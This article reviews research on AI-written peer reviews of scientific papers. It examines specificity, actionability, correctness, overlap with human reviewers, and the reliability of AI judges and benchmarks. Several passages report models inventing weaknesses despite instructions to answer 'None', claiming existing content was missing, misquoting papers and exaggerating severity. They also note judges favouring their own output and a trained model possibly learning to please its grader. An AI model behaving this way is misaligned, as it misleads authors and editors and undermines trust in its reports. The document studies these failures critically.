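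But Gusev's instructions counted two problems as the same only if they concerned the same element of the paper, so his measure has the same limit as the shuffling test. The 0.4% confirms that reviewers don't make literally the same criticism of every paper, but it doesn't measure how many of their criticisms would fit another paper with a word or two changed.

### Counting references to the paper

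Counting how often a review refers to specific parts of a paper is easier than measuring whether its comments would fit other papers. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, and counted references to figures, tables, sections, equations and similar elements. Human reviews averaged 2.26 references, GPT-5's averaged 2.47, and those from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 4.96. Reviews from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 averaged only 0.84 and 0.74.

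GPT-5's reviews averaged 1,449 tokens, compared with 532 for the human reviews. Relative to length, GPT-5 made fewer references, about 1.7 per 1,000 tokens compared with 4.2 for people.

Fichtl and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-5 and got a very different result. On their 50 ICLR papers, it made about 113 references per review, or roughly one every 30 words. Human reviews of those papers averaged 1.3. Slight differences in counting can't explain the 45-fold difference between the two teams' GPT-5 results. The instructions probably explain much more of it. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 write each field of the ICLR form separately, and their prompt for journal papers asked for evidence such as a figure or table number. Żurawicki and colleagues also found that a more detailed prompt raised the count by a factor of 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model.

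If a sentence in the prompt can change the number of references this much, that number is a poor measure of how well a model has understood the paper. In the data of Żurawicki and colleagues, it correlated only modestly with the ratings of a model trained on human judgements of reviews (0.39 for AI reviews and 0.30 for human ones).

Fichtl and colleagues therefore also searched for stock complaints that would fit almost any machine learning paper, such as requests for "real-world datasets" or for an analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on settings the researchers chose). The differences between models were large:

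| Reviewer | How often each stock complaint appeared |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 to 37 of 50 papers |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2 to 24 of 50 papers |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 8 of 50 papers |
| Human | at most 14 of 192 reviews |

GPT-5 did well at making its comments specific to the paper, especially given that its reviews were more than seven times as long as the human ones and had far more room for filler. Llama, an open model released the same year, did much worse. One of its reviews advised that the paper "could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity" but never named a hyperparameter.

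A separate automatic measure of how fine-grained a text is gave a similar ranking. At both ICLR and *Nature Communications*, GPT-5's reviews were more detailed than the human ones, while Llama's and Qwen's were more general.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PeerCheck*, asked people to judge specificity directly. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all older than GPT-5, and compared three ways of generating a review:

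- a plain prompt
- a revised prompt, which asked for at least one concrete comparison among the strengths and for specific equations, figures or settings in the weaknesses
- the revised prompt plus retrieval, in which software also gave the model human reviews from a collection covering other papers

Annotators with reviewing experience then compared these reviews with a human review for each of 40 papers. They picked the most specific review and the most faithful one, meaning the one whose claims the paper best supported.

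| Review | Picked as most specific | Picked as most faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Revised prompt | 45.2% | 27.5% |
| Human | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Revised prompt plus retrieval | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Plain prompt | 11.6% | 15.2% |

The models rarely beat the human reviewer on specificity with a plain prompt, but they won more often than they lost with the revised one. A good part of the vagueness people complain about therefore comes from how they write their prompts. But the human reviews were still the most faithful to the paper, and a detailed comment that misdescribes the paper may be worse for the author than a vague one.

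The revised prompt also told the models to sound human, for instance by hedging with "I might be missing...". Chen and colleagues tested the content requirements and the style instructions separately to see which mattered, using an automatic score for references grounded in the paper. The plain prompt scored 15.0 and the full revised prompt 41.8. The content requirements alone scored 47.4, while the style instructions alone scored only 7.2.

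Faithfulness showed the opposite pattern in this test. The style-only reviews scored highest, at 0.77, and those with only the content requirements scored lowest, at 0.50. This makes sense, since a vague comment contains less that can be wrong. In a separate check of individual claims, however, the revised prompt reduced the share of unsupported claims from about 21% to 17%. It's unclear whether asking for specifics made the reviews less accurate overall.

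Retrieval raised the plain prompt's specificity score from 15.0 to 35.0 but cut the revised prompt's from 41.8 to 19.2. Perhaps the retrieved reviews served as useful examples with the plain prompt, but drew the output away from the manuscript when the instructions were already good.

In one of the team's examples, revising the prompt added a comment specific to the paper but did not remove a generic one. The paper under review described a method for generating artificial text from private data, with a mathematical limit on how much the text could reveal about any one person. The plain prompt produced comments that the experiments used only English, that the paper lacked theory, and that the authors should try more hyperparameters. The revised prompt produced the comment about English again, but also the point that the privacy guarantee did not account for hyperparameter tuning, which is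 a real question about this method.

The human reviewer instead pointed out that the paper misreported an earlier study's good results with such artificial text as poor, and that it claimed as new some techniques others had already published. A reviewer has to know the earlier work to notice these errors, and an instruction to cite figures and equations doesn't supply that knowledge.

### High scores for generic reviews

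Many studies skip human raters and have an AI judge give each review an overall score. Fichtl and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full manuscript and one review at a time, and had it score the review from 1 to 7. The instructions included, as an example of a 1, a generic review that would suit any paper.

| Reviewer | ICLR 2026 | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.8 | 5.9 |
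| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.6 |

On the ICLR papers, Llama tied with the human reviewers even though it almost never referred to particular places in the paper and relied heavily on stock complaints. Qwen did much better than the human reviewers, even though its reviews were less fine-grained than theirs. Llama fell behind on the journal papers, where 5 of its 31 reviews degenerated into strings of empty praise, one of them 64 sentences long.

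GPT-5 rated its own reviews here, and language models tend to favour their own output. It gave its ICLR reviews an average of 5.0 out of 5 for evidence, with no variation, so we can't use the score to tell its better reviews from its worse ones. Baumann and colleagues found that restyling a paper can raise the scores that AI reviewers give it.

Fichtl and colleagues conclude that overall scores can overestimate the quality of AI reviews. Their evidence is good for Qwen and Llama but weaker for GPT-5, whose reviews also did well on measures of references, detail and stock complaints. No experts rated the reviews, so the team couldn't measure how much of GPT-5's three-point lead over the human reviewers was justified.

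## Can authors act on the comments?

A comment can be specific to a paper and still leave its authors unsure what to do. "The handling of the 61 dropouts in Table 3 is unconvincing" fits only the invented blood pressure trial and points to the right table, but the authors would have to guess whether the reviewer wants another analysis, a longer explanation or a weaker conclusion. Human reviewers often leave authors guessing too. When Mun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score ICLR reviewers' comments on five qualities, actionability averaged lowest, at 3.49 out of 5, while the other four each averaged at least 4.36.

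### How researchers measure it

One method is to have people rate comments, then train a model to reproduce their ratings. Sadallah and colleagues did this in 2025 with RevUtil, a set of 1,430 rated review comments. Kuznetsov and colleagues used the resulting scorer and reported moderate agreement with human raters on actionability (a weighted kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the scorer receives only the comment, not the paper. Its scores therefore can't reflect whether the request makes sense.

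Another method is to check whether a comment states what to change, where and how. For *RbtAct*, an AI judge compared two comments at a time, looking for these details and for something checkable, such as a number to report. The judge had to choose one comment as better even if both were useless.

Researchers can also look at how authors responded, either in their replies to reviewers or in later versions of the paper.

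### GoodPoint: learning from authors' replies

Mun and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the ICLR replies for *GoodPoint*. The model split the discussions into single comments, each with its reply, then recorded whether the authors agreed and what they offered to do. The authors might promise a revision, defer the point, refer to something already in the paper, or decline to change anything. A comment counted as successful if it was valid and actionable.

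Two team members checked 111 of these comments and agreed on validity 87.4% of the time. But their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0 because almost all the comments were valid. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the labels identify the rare comments that authors reject.

The team used the labels to train Qwen3-8B. The model first learned to imitate successful comments from about 6,000 papers, then to prefer the better of two sets of comments. In some pairs, the better set had more comments that authors had accepted. In others, GPT-5 mini had created the worse set by making good comments generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

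New comments have no author reply, so the team trained another model to predict one and combined it with a quality filter. By this measure, training raised Qwen's success rate from 8.0% to 14.7%, still far below Gemini 3 Flash's 37.9%. But the predictor is fairly weak. In a test on 1,000 human comments, of which authors had accepted 864, it judged validity correctly 71.7% of the time. Always answering "valid" would have scored 86.4%, though the team had balanced the predictor's training data to discourage this. The ranking of the models is plausible, but the percentages are a poor estimate of how many comments authors would use.

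A small study with real authors is more informative. Thirteen researchers, mostly PhD students in language processing, each rated five randomly chosen comments per model on their own paper:

| Model | Agreed with the comment | Would revise or defer | Specificity (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 58.1% | 40.3% | 3.50 | 2.77 |
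| Qwen3-8B | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.89 | 2.25 |

Authors would act on somewhat more than half of Gemini's comments, if we count deferring to future work as acting. The training made Qwen's comments significantly more specific and helpful, but the gains in agreement and willingness to act were not statistically significant, with only about 65 comments per model.

Authors accepted 86.4% of human comments in the predictor's test set, compared with Gemini's 72.3%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the authors in the test set were replying in public to people who would help decide on their paper, while the 13 volunteers could disagree freely.

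One volunteer found a comment from the untrained Qwen too vague to act on or even to judge, and another thought one of Gemini's comments was a hallucination. Some of the models' suggestions were already in the paper. Authors rejected a human reviewer's comment and pointed to existing content in 1.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 24.2% for the models.

### ActReview: turning rebuttals into revision plans

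Reviewers often describe a problem without suggesting a remedy, and the authors then propose one in their rebuttal (their written reply). *ActReview* uses these rebuttals to teach a model what the reviewer could have suggested. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't justify combining two techniques, SIR and AIR. The authors replied that the techniques played different roles and cited their experiments. From this exchange, GPT-5.4 suggested testing SIR alone, AIR alone and both together under identical settings, and adding the results to the experiments section. The model was told not to mention the rebuttal.

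The team built about 40,000 training examples this way from 15,819 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and the language processing conference EMNLP. Each suggestion covers what to revise, where, how, and what the revision should achieve. Human auditors accepted 84.8% of a sample of 500.

The ActReview model also started from Qwen3-8B. It receives a paper and one of 17 types of weakness, such as missing comparisons, and either states the problem or answers "None". It then writes a suggestion for each problem. After learning from the examples, it was trained with reinforcement learning, writing eight answers at a time and receiving a reward for each. GPT-5.4 based most of the reward on a scoring guide it had written for that paper and weakness. Under one guide, a good suggestion had to propose an experiment that varied the curvature of 3D shapes and name a metric, while a request for "more experiments"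 lost marks.

For the main test, GPT-5.4 compared the model's output with each rival's on 1,000 cases. Two graduate-level annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, did the same for 200 of them. The table gives the trained model's win rate for suggestions, with ties counted as half a win, so 50 means the two were level:

| Rival | Actionability, human judges | Actionability, GPT-5.4 | Technical accuracy, human judges |
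|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1, same output format | 59.7 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 57.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same output format | 64.9 | 60.1 | 56.1 |
| RbtAct | 54.5 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7 | 57.9 | 61.6 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 74.5 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 77.3 | 84.4 | 69.4 |

The new model's largest wins are over OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer, two models built to write reviews. Neither was trained on this task, which explains part of the gap. Human judges only slightly preferred the new model to plain GPT-5.1 and to RbtAct, the team's earlier model. With 200 cases, the margin of error is up to about seven points, so those preferences could be chance. Asking GPT-5.1 and Gemini for the same what-where-how format didn't improve their results.

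GPT-5.4 rewrote the training data, wrote the scoring guides, gave most of the rewards and then judged the main test, so the trained model could have learned to write comments that GPT-5.4 scores highly rather than comments that help authors. But human judges preferred the trained model in every comparison in the table, and Claude, which had no part in the training, gave similar win rates against three of the other systems. The overall gain in actionability therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's judgments. The evidence for writing a separate scoring guide for each paper comes only from GPT-5.4, because no other judge compared that method with a single general guide.

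Other human ratings in *ActReview* suggest that the model's advantage comes partly from being better at turning sound criticisms into plans, rather than from judging the science better. In a blinded test on 100 cases, the model and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same on scientific validity (1.71 and 1.70 out of 2), but 74% of the model's outputs were both valid and concrete enough to carry out, compared with 55% of GPT-5.1's.

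In a test on 175 weaknesses in newer papers, it also presented one possible fix as strictly necessary more often than GPT-5.1 did in the same format (17.1% of cases compared with 5.7%).

### What would the change cost?

Take the comment "Twelve weeks is too short" on the app trial. Suppose the authors conclude in their abstract that the app gives "lasting control of blood pressure". With the problem stated and the four parts filled in, the comment might become:

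| Part | Comment |
|---|---|
| Problem | The readings stop at week 12, so they cannot support a claim of lasting control. |
| What | Measure blood pressure again one year after the start. |
| Where | Add a column to Table 3 and update the last sentence of the abstract. |
| How | Invite all 240 patients, including the 61 who dropped out, for one clinic reading, and compare them in their original groups. |
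| Expected outcome | Readers can see whether the 6-point difference lasts. |

This request would score well on any of the scales above, but it may be a bad one. The authors would have to wait at least nine months, get new ethical approval and pay for up to 240 clinic visits. If the clinic has since offered the app to the usual-care group, the comparison no longer works.

A much easier fix would take an afternoon. The authors could replace "lasting control" with "lower blood pressure over 12 weeks". If patients also took weekly readings at home, the authors could plot them to show whether the difference was already shrinking.

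The right fix depends on the paper's purpose. A health service deciding whether to buy the app for thousands of patients needs the one-year result, which is worth the wait. For a pilot study meant to justify a larger trial, the new wording is enough. A better comment would give both options and explain what each would let the authors claim. *RbtAct* does instruct its judge to look for feasible guidance, but a judge given only the paper and the comment has no information about the authors' deadline or budget.

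### Why a long list can be a poor guide

Mun and colleagues found that a human reviewer made 5.66 comments on average, while Gemini 3 Flash made 10.79 per paper and GPT-5.2 made 20.72. The human figure must be per reviewer, because the test papers averaged 5.97 comments that more than one reviewer had made. With three or four reviewers per paper, authors would get roughly as many comments from GPT-5.2 as from all their human reviewers together.

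Human reviewers' comments are easier to prioritise than a model's. If three reviewers ask about participants who dropped out and one asks about a font size, the authors know where to start. They also have each reviewer's score to go by. A list of 20 items from one model has no such repetition, and the trivial items may be as detailed as the serious ones.

Ratings of single comments can't detect this problem. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes a score for constructiveness that works this way. A model gives each comment $c_j$ between 0 and 2 points on five scales $D_k$: actionability, specificity, justification, solution and tone. The score for a review $R$ with $n$ comments is the average:

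$$\text{MCS}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{5} D_k(c_j)$$

The formula doesn't account for how important the comments are or how much total work they require, so twenty polite, precise and well-justified requests to fix axis labels could get a perfect score of 1.

The GoodPoint author study also sampled five comments per model, so the comparison didn't reflect the length of each model's feedback. If the authors' ratings of those samples held for Gemini's full list of about 11, they would act on six comments and reject three. They would have to check all 11 against the paper to find the six.

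The order in which authors address comments also matters. If the dropout analysis in the app trial is redone and the 6-point difference disappears, any time already spent polishing the discussion is wasted. And if each of 20 comments takes half a day, the revision takes two working weeks, while authors submitting to a conference may have one week to reply.

Working through a checklist of possible weaknesses can make the list of comments even longer. *ActReview* tested models on 360 cases where, according to GPT-5.4's screening, a paper didn't have a particular type of weakness. The models had instructions to answer "None" in such cases, but GPT-5.1 described a weakness anyway in 68.6% of them, and the ActReview model did in 21.7%. At those rates, if a paper had three of the 17 types of weakness, GPT-5.1 would also report about ten that the paper didn't have, and the ActReview model would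 report about three.

Ranking the comments is an obvious remedy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that runs ten AI reviewers with different specialities, each of which makes five to ten comments. The tool groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many reviewers raised the point and the severity they assigned it. This recovers some of the information authors get when several human reviewers make the same point. But ten versions of the same model probably miss many of the same problems and tend to make the same complaints, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between ten people. Wu measured how well the comments matched human reviews of 20 papers, but didn't test whether they improved any drafts.

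### Do the revised papers get better?

The largest experiment on authors measured whether they revised at all. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed authors LLM feedback on a random half of 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024. Over the next month, these papers averaged 0.044 new versions, compared with 0.039 for the rest. That's a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one extra revision per 200 papers.

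The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback may be larger. The control group received no email, though, so part of the effect could come from reminding authors about their preprint. The team also classified the edits and saw signs of more substantive changes, but nobody judged whether the new versions were better.

Authors' accounts suggest that some make serious changes. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline, and 869 authors answered a survey. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 31% of respondents with experimental results said the feedback had prompted new experiments, and 35.4% of those with theory in their papers said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These answers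 are better evidence than a satisfaction score, but they come from authors who chose to reply, and Google researchers and the conference's chairs wrote the report.

Other studies compared papers before and after revision, but an AI revised them. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model score and criticise machine learning papers and another rewrite them. In blind comparisons, at least two of the three raters preferred the new version for 287 of 364 papers. The second model had instructions to change only the presentation, so this is good evidence that an LLM can make a paper read better, but it doesn't test whether authors can use an LLM's comments to improve the research.

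Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, let an AI agent change the code and run new experiments for 30 rejected or borderline ICLR papers. Each run took about nine hours on a large graphics processor. Over five rounds, papers improved more when the agent followed an AI reviewer's comments than when it reused one fixed self-review prompt. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. Weaknesses in the idea were much harder to fix because the agent wasn't allowed to replace a paper's central contribution. ActReview's benchmark leaves out most of these weaknesses because it only includes problems for which authors had offered a concrete revision.

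In *AppliedScientist*, the same AI reviewer wrote the comments and scored the results. A separate AI reviewer also gave later versions higher scores, but no human judged them, and AI scores are a doubtful substitute for human judgment. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers revised in response to AI reviews generally scored higher with AI reviewers. However, most of the human-written papers that still scored low after six rounds were about limitations or risks, so the reviewers may have been marking them down for their topic.

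None of these studies had experts compare papers that human authors revised with and without an LLM's comments. A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 gave AI feedback to reviewers rather than authors, and the AAAI-26 survey collected opinions.

The missing experiment, a randomised trial of LLM feedback on manuscripts, is feasible. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial with graded essays, found that students revised significantly better when their teaching assistants had AI suggestions to draw on. HealthDay (2025) reports a study of human peer review in which researchers compared the abstracts of 496 clinical trials submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the published versions. The abstracts improved in 0.9 domains on average. The trial of LLM feedback could combine these designs by sending comments to a random half of authors and having experts,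 who wouldn't know which authors had received comments, compare each draft with its revision. Generating the comments would be cheap, and most of the budget would go to the experts' time.

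## Are the criticisms correct, important and different from what humans raise?

A comment can be specific to the paper and give a clear plan for revision but still be wrong, so someone who knows the field has to check it against the manuscript. Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough check of this kind so far. Their 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the physical sciences (38), biology (30) and health (14). Of these papers, 73 came from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. Each scientist rated only papers they felt qualified to judge.

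The journals had published the human reviews of all 82 papers. The authors had posted the manuscripts as preprints before review, so the models could read the same version as the human reviewers. But in the 2023 GPT-4 study, the model mostly read papers that the authors had already revised.

The three agents, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each reviewed every paper once. They could use the authors' files and code (74% of papers had some code) and search the web, but the team blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews. In the prompt, the team told the agents to give at most five criticisms, put the most significant first and leave out minor issues, and warned them that experts would check their claims.

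The design has two weaknesses. The rating sheets identified which reviews were by AI, so scientists' opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. And the papers appeared between 2020 and 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of them, or even their reviews, and blocking websites doesn't prevent that.

### Three ratings in a fixed order

Each comment was judged first on whether it was correct, then on how significant it was, and finally on whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. A comment that failed at one step didn't go on to the next, since there is no point in rating the significance of a problem that doesn't exist. The instructions were to answer "not correct" if there was any doubt that a comment was correct.

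One consequence is that the average scores for significance and evidence leave out the comments that failed earlier. A reviewer with nine wrong comments and one brilliant one would get a perfect score for significance. Kim and colleagues therefore also report a composite, the share of all comments that are correct, significant at the highest level and well evidenced. The table shows how many comments passed each step. (Two scientists rated the comments on 27 of the papers, and those comments count twice.)

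| Reviewer | Comments rated | Correct | Also significant | Also well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 (59%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 (55%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 (51%) |
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 (48%) |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 (29%) |

The top-rated human is the reviewer who the scientist thought wrote the best human review of that paper. This is a demanding comparison, because GPT-5.2 was measured against the best of up to three people.

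When every paper counts equally, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher on the composite than the top-rated human (60.0% vs. 48.2%). Claude (53.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. All three models clearly outscored the lowest-rated human (36.2%).

On correctness alone, the models did worse than the top-rated human reviewer but better than the lowest-rated one. The top-rated human was correct in 92.3% of comments, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude, 81.9% for Gemini and 79.1% for the lowest-rated human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's comments were wrong or unclear, nearly twice the top-rated human's rate.

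The gap in correctness may not be exactly this size. Human reviewers often ask questions, such as whether the authors would recommend a certain method, which can hardly be wrong. Some scientists also marked AI comments as incorrect for relying on research published after the preprint, even when the criticism was fair. The ratings are also noisy. The scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because most comments are correct (kappa was 0.28).

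### What the five-comment limit does

The limit of five comments can make a high composite score easier to get, because the composite is a percentage and a model can list only its best points. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models, which is true in the sense that a model has few chances to say something useful.

Of the correct comments made by the top-rated human reviewers, 47% were marginal or insignificant, compared with 32% of GPT-5.2's. Human referees normally include small corrections as well as major objections. The models had instructions to leave out marginal or insignificant comments, and the human reviewers presumably didn't.

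Counting useful comments gives a different result from comparing percentages. The scientists filled in 109 rating sheets, one per paper and rater. On average, about 5.0 of the top-rated human's comments per sheet passed all three steps, roughly twice as many as GPT-5.2's 2.4. The human also made a larger number of minor comments.

A fairer test would have compared GPT-5.2's comments with the human's five most important ones. Liang and colleagues made a similar adjustment in 2023, when they cut one reviewer's list to the length of GPT-4's. Without that adjustment, we can't tell how much of the 12-point lead comes from better judgement and how much from the instructions. The five-comment limit can't explain the models' lower correctness, because a model that picks its five safest criticisms should be wrong less often than one that lists everything.

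When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, against 32.1% for Claude's and 30.3% for Gemini's. Kim and colleagues say this agrees with the composite, and the models do rank in the same order. But GPT-5.2 was well ahead of the best human on the composite, while here the scientists preferred the human slightly more than half the time. A likely reason is that the human made more useful comments. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the worst human review in 73.4% of cases.

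### Points that no human raised

The team counted two reviewers' comments as the same if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. For example, a complaint that Figure 2 has no error bars and a complaint about its colours are different criticisms of the same figure, so they don't match. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of the 164 pairs that people had also labelled, and the team corrected the results for the model's known error rates.

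One AI reviewer made 27.1% of the comments that a human reviewer had made, and a second human made 25.8%. GPT-4 had a similarly small lead over humans in 2023. The newer models reached this level even though they made about half as many comments as the average human. They also commented on 64.2% of the parts of the paper that a human reviewer had commented on, compared with 43.8% for a second human. The models therefore tend to comment on the same parts of a paper as human reviewers, but often raise different criticisms.

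About 26% of the AI comments matched nothing in any of the human reviews. The 2023 study did not determine whether such comments were insights or mistakes. Here, the scientists rated 81.8% of the unmatched comments as correct, about the same as for the matched ones (84.4%). Somewhat fewer of the unmatched comments passed all three steps (48.1%, compared with 54.8%), but that is still about the same as the top-rated human's score.

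So about one AI comment in eight was new and good on all three criteria. At about four comments per review, an author could expect one such comment for every two AI reviews.

Some of the new points were serious. One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch whose sensor took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini found a half-second delay in the main loop of the authors' code, which would limit the patch to about two readings a second. The scientist who rated this comment wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code, and that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong. The authors may have submitted a different version of the code from the one they used. GPT-5.2 found that another paper's code for predicting protein interactions used the test data to choose the best version of the model, so the reported accuracy was probably too high.

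The scientists praised this kind of work most often. Of 132 remarks about a specific strength, 45 were about statistics and methods, 28 about reading code, 27 about specialist technical knowledge and 15 about noticing contradictions between sections. Human reviewers could do most of this too, but it takes hours, and one scientist admitted to not checking code regularly for that reason.

### Why three AI reviews are not three opinions

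When several reviews by one model contain the same criticism, that is weaker evidence of a real problem than when several people make it. Using three different models doesn't fully solve this. When Kim and colleagues paired comments by two different models on the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs contained the same criticism, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

These percentages differ from the 25.8% above because they are shares of all possible pairs of comments. If two people make nine comments each and have two in common, each shares 22% of their comments with the other, but only 2.5% of the 81 possible pairs match. If two models make four comments each and have one in common, each shares 25% of its comments, and 6.3% of the 16 possible pairs match. Shorter lists can therefore produce a higher percentage of matching pairs even when the share of comments in common is about the same,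 so the limit of five comments exaggerates the difference between models and humans.

The human figure is also uncertain. It was 6.0% before the correction for GPT-5.4's errors, and the corrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 7.7%. None of the labelled pairs used for the correction were between two humans. So "six times as much overlap" is too precise, but the models clearly overlap more than the humans do.

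Coverage gives another way to see this. One AI reviewer made about 27% of a human's comments. If three AI reviewers were independent, and every human comment were equally easy to make, together they should have made

$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^3 \approx 61\%$$

The actual figure was 46.3%. Some of the shortfall arises because certain comments are hard for any reviewer to make, and the rest comes from repetition.

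One of the papers presented NequIP, a machine learning method for simulating atoms. The paper claimed that NequIP needed a thousandth of the data of an older method, because it did better with 133 training examples than the older method did with 133,500. All three models criticized this comparison. Claude's review recommended showing how both methods improved with more data, Gemini's recommended training the older method on the same 133 examples, and GPT-5.2's said that the training and test examples might have been too similar. The scientist commented that the three reviews made very similar points and together would have missed many substantial ones that a human raised.

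In another case, GPT-5.2 and Gemini made the same objection to a paper on deaths during heatwaves and the COVID-19 pandemic, and even quoted the same sentence from it. Although the models come from different companies, they presumably learned from much of the same text. If they make the same error about a field, adding a second or third model won't correct it.

Adding one AI review to a set of human ones has no such drawback. A model and a human made the same criticism in 5.1% of pairs, which is close to the figure for two humans. Replacing all three humans with the three models would lose much more, because the models together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the humans did but made less than half of the humans' criticisms.

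### What the scientists complained about

The scientists could also explain their ratings in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these explanations into 16 weaknesses, and five weaknesses account for almost three quarters of them.

**Ignoring what is normal in the field** (54 remarks). Claude criticised an ecology paper because its models explained only 5–36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist replied that 36% is impressive in ecology. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but teams at CERN keep those details internal and nobody expects them to publish them.

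**Asking for too much** (46). One paper compared brain changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders with maps of gene activity. Claude objected that the maps came from healthy people. This is true, but maps from patients don't exist for all of these disorders, so the authors could do little more than mention the limitation.

**Calling something missing when it is there** (37). Claude wrote that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. The correction was in lines 489–496, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues blame memory limits, since an agent that has read too many files replaces earlier material with a summary. Memory limits can't be the only cause, though. Gemini claimed a paper on MRI scanning didn't describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part of the text had no subheading.

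**Repeating the other models** (28), as with NequIP.

**Being vague or long-winded** (24). GPT-5.2 began its review of the same MRI paper with six paragraphs about biological safety, although the paper was mainly about engineering. Gemini found a real inconsistency in a study of farming and biodiversity but didn't suggest how to fix it.

The less common weaknesses include several plain errors. GPT-5.2 made a major criticism out of a typo in a caption (1000 instead of 100). Gemini took "universal" to mean that a result holds everywhere, but physicists use the word for data that fall on one curve after rescaling. Claude said a chart had no error bars, but it showed them as small grey lines. Gemini also misquoted one paper and then criticised the authors for the misquoted claim. Nine remarks were about citing work that appeared after the preprint, which would be much less of a problem with new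 manuscripts.

The most common complaints were therefore about severity rather than facts. The composite doesn't measure this, because none of its three questions covers exaggeration. One scientist called GPT-5.2's criticism of a paper on bacterial communities "harsh, but correct". A comment like that can pass all three steps and still lead an editor who doesn't know the field to reject a sound paper.

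There is little evidence for the abstract's claim that humans don't share these 16 weaknesses. The team didn't sort remarks about human reviewers in the same way, and some scientists noted that a human had made the same mistake. One wrote that the AI reviewer, like one of the human reviewers, hadn't read the earlier papers the authors cited. The numbers also cover only what the scientists chose to mention, so they aren't error rates.

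### Newer models and rival tools

Expert ratings are too expensive to repeat for every new model. The team therefore built PeerReview Bench, which has an AI judge answer the same three questions for reviews of 78 papers. Precision is the share of a model's comments that pass all three steps. Recall is the share of good human comments that the model also made, where "good" means that the scientists had passed them on all three. F1 again combines the two. The table shows seven of the twelve models tested:

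| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 | 3.3 |

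The newer model from each of the three American companies scored no better than the older one, and Gemini's score halved. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer comments than their predecessors, which lowers recall, so the scores don't necessarily mean that the models got worse at reviewing. The limit of five comments also keeps all the recall scores low.

The precision figures look unreliable because the AI judge seems too lenient, and more so with some models than others. The scientists passed 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments on all three steps, while the judge passed 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%, but for Gemini 3.0 Pro they are almost equal (50.2% and 53.4%). The benchmark used a slightly later version of the agent software, but that hardly explains the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2.

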